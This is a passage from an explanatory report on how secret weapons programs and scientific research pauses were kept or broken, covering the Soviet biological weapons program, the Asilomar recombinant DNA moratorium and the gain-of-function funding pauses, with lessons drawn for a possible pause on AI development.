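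Meselson told reporters, "This is definitive proof," according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. It was very strong proof that anthrax had escaped from the compound, but weaker proof that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, since the convention allows work on anthrax for protection and a Russian general said the facility had been developing a vaccine. To show a violation, outsiders needed people from inside the program to tell them what the laboratory was for and how much anthrax it was making.

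The secrecy also did more immediate harm. Guillemin (2002), in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, uses Sverdlovsk as an example of how a government that withholds information about a disease misleads its own doctors and can delay diagnosis.

### Defectors and site visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed the scale of the Soviet program. The American and British ambassadors complained in Moscow the following May, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any weapons work and kept some rooms closed. The visitors found no weapon but left much more suspicious.

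Alibek was part of a Soviet team that made a return visit to American sites in December 1991, and he writes that the trip convinced him that the United States really had stopped its biological weapons program. He left for America in 1992. Because he had worked near the top of the Soviet organization, he could tell the Americans about more of it than Pasechnik, who had known mostly his own institute and its partners.

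By then the Soviet Union was gone and Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, was president of Russia. In April 1992 he confirmed that the program had existed and banned further work. In May he told a newspaper that military research had caused the outbreak. Russia's declaration to the UN that year acknowledged an offensive program that lasted until March 1992 but denied that there had been stockpiles.

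In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, starting with civilian facilities and moving to military ones once they had settled the rules. American and British teams visited more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russians toured pharmaceutical plants in the United States and Britain. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, later described how the arrangement failed over access to the military sites. Russia wanted strict reciprocity, Western governments worried about their companies' secrets, and the visits had ended by the mid-1990s. No foreign inspector has been inside the main Russian military laboratories.

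Kazakhstan, by contrast, did not want the large Biopreparat factory at Stepnogorsk that it inherited at independence, and let American specialists in to help dismantle it. Outsiders therefore know fairly well what happened to that part of the program.

### How long secret programs stayed secret

The Soviet Union was in violation of the convention from March 1975, when it took effect. The United States formally accused it in January 1984, about nine years later. The first insider defected after 14 years, and the Russian government confessed after 17. Detection therefore took between nine and 17 years, depending on how much proof one requires. A skeptical government could reasonably have waited for the confession, because it couldn't check the intelligence behind the 1984 accusation.

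South Africa, also a party to the convention, began a secret chemical and biological program called Project Coast in 1981. Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention when it started its main biological program in the mid-1980s.

| Country | Secret work under way | Proof | Lag | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | From 1975, when the treaty took effect | 1992 | 17 years | Defectors, then a new government |
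| South Africa | From 1981 | 1998 | 17 years | Criminal investigation and hearings after the end of apartheid |
| Iraq | From about 1985 | 1995 | 10 years | UN inspectors, then a defector |

In two of the three cases, the full story came out only after the regime had fallen. The table also leaves out any undiscovered programs, so the true average lag is probably longer.

Iraq is the one case in which inspectors, more than defectors, exposed the program. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave them far more power than any treaty does, including the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq denied having had biological weapons. The inspectors found from its import records that it had bought far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and they kept asking where the rest had gone. Even with this much access, getting a proper admission took four years. Iraq admitted in July 1995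 that it had made biological agents, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted putting them into weapons.

Iraq said that it had destroyed its weapons in 1991 but could not document this to the inspectors' satisfaction. The United States and Britain concluded that it still had some and invaded in 2003. The American-led survey team that searched the country afterward found no biological weapons. The same governments had earlier badly underestimated the Soviet program, which suggests that under a ban without trusted verification, governments can miss a real program or believe in one that does not exist.

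Biological programs are also unusually easy to hide. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant from outside, and it is much harder to spot by satellite than, for example, a large AI data center. The Pentagon's home-made germ factory was meant to test how easily such a site could be hidden.

### Attempts to add inspections

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have given the convention an inspection system. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, inspectors would have visited some at random, and a state could have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. The US negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would put American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

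The first objection is partly right. Random visits to declared sites would not have led anyone to an undeclared military laboratory, and the 1991 visits to Biopreparat show how much a determined host can conceal. But those visits raised well-founded suspicions, and regular visits from 1975 on would probably have shortened the lag by some years. Inspections would also have been a little awkward for the Pentagon and the CIA, which had projects under way that they would have had to explain.

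China's record gives some idea of what the 1972 convention loses by having no inspectors. In 1997 China declared a small chemical weapons program under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, more than 500 inspections have verified that the program is gone. The State Department believes that China also had a biological program, from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China has never acknowledged one, and the department has no information showing that China dismantled it. Inspections mostly confirm what a state has chosen to declare, so this comparison reveals little about hidden weapons. But inspections do let a state that has ended its program prove it.

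The parties took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). By February 2026 the delegates agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a further group to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to focus on the basic ban and the duty to destroy old weapons. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some of them wanted to include the promise to share technology for peaceful purposes. The delegates also disagreed about whether to mention "legally-binding" measures.

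At the August session in Geneva, negotiators settled almost all the wording on what the verification talks might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) put the share of the whole report agreed, formally or informally, at 93.5%. That figure overstates the progress, because the working group decides by consensus and no paragraph binds anyone until every state accepts the complete text. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

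The last session opened on December 7, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even complete success in Geneva would only start another round of talks, and the next review conference after 2027 is not until 2032.

### Who is cheating now

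In its April 2025 report, the State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programs today. It believes that Iran has not given up its intention to do such research, and it has concerns about Chinese military work on toxins. In Russia, it says, the Soviet program "was absorbed, not dismantled", and has since "continued and evolved".

The public evidence for this is rather thin. The department points to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viral weapons, to Russia's incomplete declarations, and to a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old program. This evidence is consistent with a hidden weapons program, but also with a country that is secretive about its past and is modernizing its defensive laboratories. Presumably the classified version contains more evidence.

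American findings on Russia have also changed over time. In 2005 the State Department charged that Moscow "continues to maintain" an offensive program, as the Arms Control Association (2005) reported. In 2012 the department said it was "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, according to Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*. By 2021 it was again making the firm accusation, in a finding quoted in a bill in the US Congress. Russia may have stopped and restarted, but it seems more likely that successive administrations read similar evidence differently or disagreed about how much to say in public.

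Russia also makes accusations. In October 2026, it and 17 other countries asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to review how the UN investigates the possible use of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Without inspectors whom both sides accept, neither side can prove its own compliance or the other's violations.

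### Was the ban hollow?

One reading of this history is that the convention did nothing, because the states that kept it had already lost interest in the weapons and the state that wanted them most signed and carried on. Downs and colleagues raised this problem about treaties that require little beyond what states would do anyway, and it fits the American case closely. Nixon gave up the weapons more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and Britain had ended its offensive program in the 1950s, so the treaty caused neither decision.

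The more favorable reading is that the convention kept old programs from coming back, discouraged new ones, and drove the remaining ones into expensive secrecy. It deserves less credit for ending programs, since the two best-known Western ones had already ended. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls it an "underlying success" that biological weapons never spread in the way many commentators had feared.

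The numbers offer some support for that. In the late 1980s American officials spoke publicly of about ten countries that had biological weapons or were seeking them. The 2025 report accuses two countries of having programs now. The lists are not strictly comparable, though, because the 2025 one covers only parties to the convention, and intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated such programs. Nuclear deterrence and the impracticality of the weapons would also have put many countries off even without the treaty.

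Secrecy made the Soviet program harder to run and less useful. Biopreparat needed a civilian cover story, and its scientists could not publish their best work. A government also can't deter anyone with a weapon it denies having. The program still employed tens of thousands of people, so a rich and closed state could evidently tolerate these drawbacks. The treaty probably mattered more at the end. Because of it, the American and British ambassadors could complain in 1990 about a broken promise rather than object to a legal weapons program. It also gave Yeltsin a standard to return to when he wanted to show that Russia had changed.

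### Did the treaty displace the Soviet program?

Some displacement clearly happened, since work that had belonged to the military spread to a nominally civilian organization and became harder to see. Leakage would mean that the treaty made the program bigger, which is much less clear.

Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet program would have grown even without the convention. It was more than forty years old, and Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in genetics whether or not there was a treaty. According to Zaikov's memo, the twelve civilian organizations joined in 1971, the year before the convention opened for signature. That date is not conclusive, because diplomats were already finishing the text that year and Soviet leaders knew the treaty was coming.

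American restraint could also have encouraged the Soviets in two ways. They may have seen a chance to get ahead, or they may have thought the Americans were cheating. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American program had continued in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that US counterintelligence had fed Moscow false hints of such a program. If he is right, the United States helped to persuade the Soviets that it was still developing biological weapons after it had stopped.

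Even a small effect of this kind would matter, because the Soviet program was much larger than the American one. Suppose the renunciation removed 3,000 American jobs. If one in twenty of the 60,000 Soviet jobs existed because of American restraint, that would be 3,000 jobs, a leakage rate of 100%. If it was one in a hundred, that would be 600 jobs, a rate of 20%. Nobody can tell from the available evidence which case is closer to the truth, and the Russian military archives that might settle the question are closed.

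## The recombinant DNA moratorium in participants' accounts and archives

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with spliced DNA. Seven months later, at a conference on the California coast, about 150 scientists agreed on terms for resuming. The participants in this pause left tape recordings, minutes, letters, interviews and memoirs, whereas the archives of the Soviet weapons program are closed to historians. But many participants badly wanted to do the experiments, and many were later proud of having waited, so their accounts are imperfect evidence of whether everyone did wait.

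### What the biologists put off

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA with an enzyme that recognizes a specific short sequence. The enzyme EcoRI leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way, so frog DNA will join bacterial DNA. The biologist attaches the foreign gene to a carrier, or vector, and puts it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The vector is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. The bacteria then copy the foreign gene every time they divide, which biologists call cloning the gene. If they can also follow the gene's instructions, they may make a useful protein such as insulin.

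Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, shelved an experiment of his own before he asked other scientists to hold back. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg put the work on hold. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that this left an opening for Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 1973 they cloned bacterial genes without using a tumor virus. Cohen already worked on plasmids and might well have done this anyway, so Berg's restraint probably affected who did it first more than whether it was done.

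Boyer described the work at a conference that June. The audience was alarmed enough to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study, and the Academy turned to Berg. His committee's letter asked scientists to defer experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance, toxins or DNA from animal viruses. It asked them only to "carefully weigh" putting other animal DNA into bacteria. This left much of the field open, including the cloning of frog genes, which Cohen and Boyer had already done with Berg's student John Morrow.

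Cohen and Boyer signed the letter too. Cohen had worried that a committee without plasmid experts would restrict his field, and had threatened to write his own letter, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, from 1975 to 1981.

### From a pause to a rulebook

The conference met at Asilomar, in Pacific Grove, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the final guest list of about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists what might happen if someone fell ill and sued. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter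 themselves.

The next morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority voted in favor. Just before lunch the meeting approved a provisional statement that matched precautions to estimated risk and kept some experiments off limits. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

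One day later, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, according to the National Library of Medicine. P1 required ordinary good practice, P3 a laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The guidelines also graded the bacteria, and the middle grade required weakened strains of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

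The moratorium ended in February 1975, but some experiments still had to wait because few laboratories met the P3 standard and hardly any met P4. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation of the rules to the end of 1978. The NIH loosened them further in the early 1980s. By about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions, according to the ethicist LeRoy Walters in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir.

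### Whether everyone complied

The National Library of Medicine's history claims that scientists universally observed the moratorium but gives no evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence could fully support the claim, since there were no inspectors. Neither Yi nor Fredrickson, who both used archives and interviews, reports a violation during those seven months. There are also some positive signs of compliance. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. In France, the state research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews that summer.

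Scientists also had little to gain from violating the moratorium. They could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have revealed the violation. Fredrickson calls experimental science "the antithesis of secrecy" for this reason. But this argument applies less to failed experiments, which scientists often leave unpublished. Some in the same community had also broken a safety agreement a few years earlier. The NIH had shared hybrid tumor viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep it.

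The largest gap in the evidence concerns the Soviet Union. Its scientists came to Asilomar and endorsed the outcome, but Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of this "affable" delegation were involved in the secret Soviet biological weapons program. This doesn't show that anyone in Moscow did the deferred experiments in 1974, and Soviet genetics may have been too far behind. But nobody outside the country could have known whether the experiments were taking place.

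The moratorium was easy to keep in several ways. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and Boyer's had supplied the key enzyme to others. Several of the people best placed to do the experiments had signed the letter, and they knew a conference would consider the question early in 1975. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation, since people had to give up little.

Even so, the moratorium caused tension among scientists. In a May 1975 interview that Cassata and de Chadarevian found in the archives (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025), the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann said some Europeans suspected the Americans of setting up a "closed shop", in which they kept exploring their early results while telling everyone else to wait. At Asilomar, Watson called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organizers, demanded to know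 what had changed in six months. It seems doubtful that goodwill alone would have sustained the pause for several years.

### Cambridge and Porton Down

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about it in a weekly newspaper and called hearings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work that summer and appointed a citizens' board to study the risks. The board reported in January 1977, and the council then passed an ordinance that banned P4 work and added conditions to the NIH rules for other recombinant DNA research. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained to his university that the city now forbade research that the NIH allowed.

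Some work moved while Harvard biologists waited for their own laboratory. They borrowed bench space at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, at MIT and elsewhere. But MIT is also in Cambridge and was under the same ordinance, so for those who went there the obstacle must have been the lack of a laboratory rather than the city's rules. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978) reports that the new laboratory opened on the night of October 31, 1978, a few weeks before the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Harvard had announced the plan in February 1976. The city was not responsible for the whole delay, since planning and construction would have taken much of that time anyway.

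The best-known move was that of Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who wanted to clone the human insulin gene. The NIH guidelines required P4 containment for this work. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes flying a team of students and postdocs to England with "a laboratory in a kit". They spent a month at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, where they could use P4 rooms with showers and gas masks.

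Gilbert's group failed to clone the human insulin gene in Britain. In a second interview, the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, he explains that they thought they had found it, but discovered at home that they had the rat gene from their earlier work, traces of which had contaminated their glass plates. Yi writes that the group was limited to cloning rat genes in Britain, which matches what they brought back but not what Gilbert says they were trying to do. Gilbert is probably right about the aim, since the group would not have needed a P4 laboratory on another continent to repeat its own rat experiment, and the story reflects poorly on him.

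The captions to these interviews attribute the trip to the moratorium, but the moratorium had ended in 1975. The obstacles were the P4 requirement and the Cambridge ban on P4 work. The whole experiment moved abroad, which counts as displacement under the city's ban but not under the NIH guidelines, because Gilbert did the work under the containment they required.

### Companies outside the rules

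The NIH guidelines were conditions on grants. They had a wide reach at first because the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, but a company that took no federal money could legally ignore them. Their reach shrank quickly. Scheffler estimates that commercial work soon made up 95% or more of all use of the technique. Funders also relied on grant conditions in the later pauses on virus research.

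Boyer co-founded one of the first such companies, Genentech, in April 1976. He was reluctant to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 he hired chemists at a California hospital to build an insulin gene from scratch. The strictest rules covered natural DNA from animals, which might carry unknown viral genes along with the desired gene. A synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put in, and the guidelines did not prevent its use. This approach removed the hazard the rules addressed, though one could also call it a loophole. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan." In September 1978 Genentech and its partners got bacteria to make human insulin.

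Congress considered bills that would have covered industry but passed none. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (*Science*, 1983) acknowledges that work on the product began before there were any federal guidelines for commercial or large-scale use. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the NIH committee, Walters writes, though a voluntary system provides little information about companies that stayed away. Stanford, which had applied for a patent on the basic technique, said it would require industrial users to follow the guidelines as a condition of their licenses, but Yi finds little evidence that this controlled them.

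Companies could also choose their town. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared that other communities would demand regulation, and Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. By contrast, when Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge, Massachusetts, despite the city's ordinance. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and according to an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought" in Cambridge, while neighboring towns were still unpredictable.

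Biogen helped Cambridge revive its rules, which a clerical mistake had repealed in 1978. Another company, the Genetics Institute, met angry residents in Somerville and Boston, neither of which had rules yet, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed recombinant DNA regulations. Predictable rules evidently do not always drive companies away, though by then these rules regulated the work and no longer stopped it.

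### Europe and the loosening of American rules

Other countries wrote their own rules, some stricter than the American ones and some looser. Britain's 1976 code demanded stricter physical containment and had a national board, which included laboratory workers and members of the public, judge experiments case by case. France was less strict about some viruses. In late 1977 its control commission approved an experiment with pieces of adenovirus, a cause of respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory, while American rules would have required the stricter P4.

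Cassata and de Chadarevian describe no American project that moved to France to take advantage of this. The two scientists who ran the adenovirus experiment were Europeans and would presumably have worked in Europe anyway. Fear of falling behind Europe had more effect than any migration. In December 1977 John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists, told an NIH hearing that the American rules on viruses were too strict. The *New York Times* reported from the meeting that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not. The NIH agreed to a joint workshop at Ascot in England, which concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. Most of the workshop's recommendations went into the relaxed guidelines of December 1978.

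European competition may therefore have shortened the American restriction without drawing much work away. But scientific opinion was also moving toward looser rules. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had already concluded that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* becoming a dangerous gut germ. So it is hard to say how much sooner the rules changed because of European competition.

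### The 1977 breach in San Francisco

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene in the plasmid pBR322. New vectors needed both approval and certification from the NIH. Ullrich knew that pBR322 had been approved but did not realize that it also needed certification. The laboratory learned of the mistake on February 4, but experiments with the plasmid continued until March 3, and the scientists went on to show that one of their clones contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the clones.

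These dates come from a report to the NIH that Yi found among the papers of a UCSF scientist. The report is dated January 20, 1978, almost a year after the laboratory discovered its error. By then, exaggerated rumors had spread, including one about a virus that nobody could kill. A reporter had telephoned Boyer, the university had investigated, and *Science* had published an article.

Goodman's group published its insulin result as work with a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before the experiment was complete. Some people suspected that three weeks was too short and that the scientists had not done the experiment as described, but this remains unproven. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists in the insulin race "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

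The breach was a minor safety matter, since the NIH was already well on the way to certifying the plasmid, but it is more troubling as evidence about compliance. The group learned it was breaking the rules, carried on for a month, and the breach became public because people gossiped. A quieter laboratory might not have been caught. The pressure had also changed since 1974, when nobody was yet racing to sell insulin.

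The NIH's power over researchers came from its grants, as a later case shows. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA without authorization, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH could not undo the experiments, but it penalized him on his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years, which would not have worked against a privately funded scientist.

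### Memories and archives

Fredrickson is a good source on what people said at Asilomar, because he checked participants' memories against the original tapes. But he was also the official responsible for the rules, and Walters, who wrote his foreword by invitation, served three terms on the committee that administered them, so both had reason to think the system had worked well.

Even honest recollections can get dates and the order of events wrong. Tooze, in recollections published by EMBO, dates the Ascot workshop to March 31, 1978, but according to the archives it took place on January 27 to 29. More importantly, he tells the story as if EMBO's safety experiment came before its case against the NIH rules. The experiment tested whether bacteria carrying DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumor virus, could infect mice or mouse cells. The results were reassuring, but according to Cassata and de Chadarevian,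 EMBO's committee discussed them in February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had relaxed its guidelines. The NIH had based that decision largely on expert judgment and other evidence.

Support for the near-unanimous vote at Asilomar also looks less firm in participants' accounts. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, told an interviewer three months later that the participants were "a bunch of innocents abroad" with hardly any experience of dangerous germs. Yet he had voted yes himself, and in 1990 he explained that this was because he had not had time to consider the issues. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the scientists were mostly excited about doing the work. Fredrickson's account supports this memory, since it describes Capron teasing the scientists about much the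 same thing in 1975.

Many of the interviews come from a collection that the historian Charles Weiner started at MIT in 1975, while events were still unfolding, which makes hindsight less of a problem. But Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, argues that the collection put the Cambridge dispute at the center of the story and made it seem bigger than it was. Historians who relied on the collection repeated that emphasis. A laboratory that changed its plans is likely to appear in the record if it was in Cambridge, but probably not if it was in Osaka or Leningrad.

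### Rival verdicts

The favorable verdict is that scientists saw a possible danger, stopped, and resumed once they had sensible rules. Walters estimates that the moratorium and the guidelines together delayed research by two or three years at most, and thinks that was prudent given what people knew. He doesn't show how he arrived at the figure. It is plausible for experiments with tumor viruses but looks too high for insulin, since Genentech produced it only four years after the Berg letter, by a method the strictest rules did not cover. Yi thinks the rules helped decide who produced insulin first, which is a different effect from delay.

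On a more political reading, the scientists accepted a short delay to keep the government out. Cobb writes that they adopted their own rules because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher. Congress did not regulate them. But by announcing a moratorium, they had told the public that the research might be dangerous, which may have provoked some of the bills that the moratorium later got credit for preventing. The moratorium also did not prevent local regulation. Cambridge passed an ordinance in 1977, which the National Library of Medicine's history overlooks when it says that none of the federal, state or local proposals of the 1970s became law.

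Yi concludes that commerce overtook the whole process. Stanford applied for its patent in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two men who had signed the letter. Cobb says that Berg was horrified to find out a few weeks before Asilomar, and that public knowledge of the patent would have made the scientists' restraint look self-serving. Yi's documents suggest that Berg knew rather earlier that Stanford was interested in a patent, though not necessarily that it had applied. Few people at Asilomar knew about the application. An anniversary essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society says that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a while but created distrust in the long run.

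These verdicts are mostly compatible. The deferral seems to have held for the intended seven months, and it allowed time to write rules. It did not prevent commercial preparations, because nobody had been asked to defer them.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

When scientists and historians returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, AI was on the program, mainly for its uses in biotechnology. Cobb, who attended, argues that societies should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and that with AI "it is already too late to do much to restrict development." Scheffler's history suggests that this is a little too gloomy, since Massachusetts towns did regulate biotechnology companies after commercial investment had begun. But the companies accepted rules that let them build, and they would have been much less likely to accept a halt.

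Money is one reason to doubt the comparison with AI. Genentech began its insulin project with $100,000 of venture capital, two years after the Berg letter. The leading AI companies have already invested many billions of dollars. They also mostly fund their own research, so, like Genentech in 1976, they fall outside any rule that works through government grants. Berg could get many of the most important people in his field to sign a letter, and most of them depended on the same funder. AI has more actors, and they compete in business as well as in science.

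An AI pause should in one respect be easier to police than the recombinant DNA moratorium, because training the largest AI models takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. A biologist could break the moratorium at an ordinary lab bench with an enzyme and some bacteria.

The biologists could also work safely before they knew how large the danger was, by using sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. The equivalent is less clear for an AI system that is valuable because people use it widely. The biologists' fears were also specific enough to test by feeding bacteria to volunteers or mice, and the results were reassuring. Tests of today's AI systems may reveal little about more capable ones. The results may also be bad, and Asilomar is no guide to that case, because the biologists never had to decide whether to keep waiting after an experiment had confirmed their fears.

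## The gain-of-function pauses, followed through grants and publications

Tests in the 1970s eased biologists' fears about recombinant DNA, but flu experiments in 2011 had more alarming results. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which react to flu much as people do. The field has since gone through a voluntary moratorium, a three-year funding pause, and a 2025 suspension that the US government has now turned into a ban. Because the government paid for much of the disputed work, outsiders can follow some of the projects through grant notices, letters and emails, but they can see very little of what private laboratories did.

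### The bird flu experiments and the first moratorium

By early 2013 about 600 people were known to have caught H5N1, and more than half of them had died, though the true death rate may be lower because mild cases are easy to miss. Virologists disagreed about whether the virus could ever spread readily among mammals. The two experiments suggested that it could, after only a few genetic changes. According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, Fouchier told *Science* that his team had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." But his altered virus was less deadly than the wild one, and none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died.

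The NIH had funded both groups. Supporters thought the work would help health officials know which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Critics worried that the altered viruses might escape, or that terrorists might learn from the published papers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who became one of the most persistent critics, also doubted that viruses in nature would evolve the same way as viruses in a laboratory.

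In early 2012 flu researchers agreed among themselves to pause experiments on how H5N1 spreads. They planned to pause for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted about a year. As with recombinant DNA, only a few laboratories could do the work, and everyone knew which ones. The moratorium delayed follow-up experiments, but two groups had already done the original ones, and both published their results while it was in force.

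Kawaoka thought the year-long pause had served its purpose, because governments had used it to issue new rules. When a second pause began in 2014, he told NPR (2014), "I do not know what else is needed."

### What the 2014 pause covered

The second pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories. Government scientists had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could contain an enhanced virus.

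The pause covered only experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It excluded computer modeling, most surveillance, tests on natural viruses, and work on isolated genes that did not produce a virus able to replicate. A laboratory could therefore keep working on the same question by other means, and the NIH encouraged this. Its staff would discuss with researchers whether they could redirect a project to experiments outside the pause, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

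The government ordered its contractors to stop but could not order scientists with existing grants to do the same. Those scientists still had a strong reason to comply, because the NIH usually pays grants one year at a time and was withholding the next installment from any project under the pause.

The White House asked researchers to stop "whether federally funded or not", according to GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), but it had no penalty for privately funded scientists who refused and did not require anyone to report their work. Nobody outside the privately funded laboratories knows how many complied. The government's biosecurity advisers later found that privately funded research of this kind goes on largely out of sight, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

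### How many projects stopped

The number of affected projects is uncertain. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reports 18 grants or contracts at 14 or more institutions, but the NIH was still discussing with the scientists which experiments fell under the pause. The NIH's infectious disease institute had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013 alone, so the pause affected only a small share of what the institute funded.

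The commonly quoted figure of 21 paused projects comes from Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, who gave it when he lifted the pause on December 19, 2017. He added that 10 of the 21 had received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives 18 projects and 7 exemptions instead. Most likely, 18 and 7 are early counts and 21 and 10 are final ones. But the report also mentions "36 initial projects" in a footnote, and the Congressional Research Service could not determine for certain which of them the government had finally paused.

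On Collins's figures, 11 of the 21 projects, or 52%, stayed on hold. The exemptions went to work on flu and MERS. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa told BuzzFeed News (*The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*) that he got his in January 2015, three months into the pause. He was adapting MERS to infect mice so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines in them. The exempted projects continued in the same laboratories with the government's permission, so they were not leakage. But because of them, the pause stopped only about half as much work as the figure of 21 suggests.

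The experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals stayed blocked. Kawaoka had government approval for more H5N1 transmission studies but had to shelve them. He spent the pause studying related genetic changes without using live virus. When it ended, he said his team would propose testing those changes on the virus itself, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Fouchier hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that had won approval before the pause. Collins thought the 11 remaining projects were probably obsolete by the time the pause ended, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

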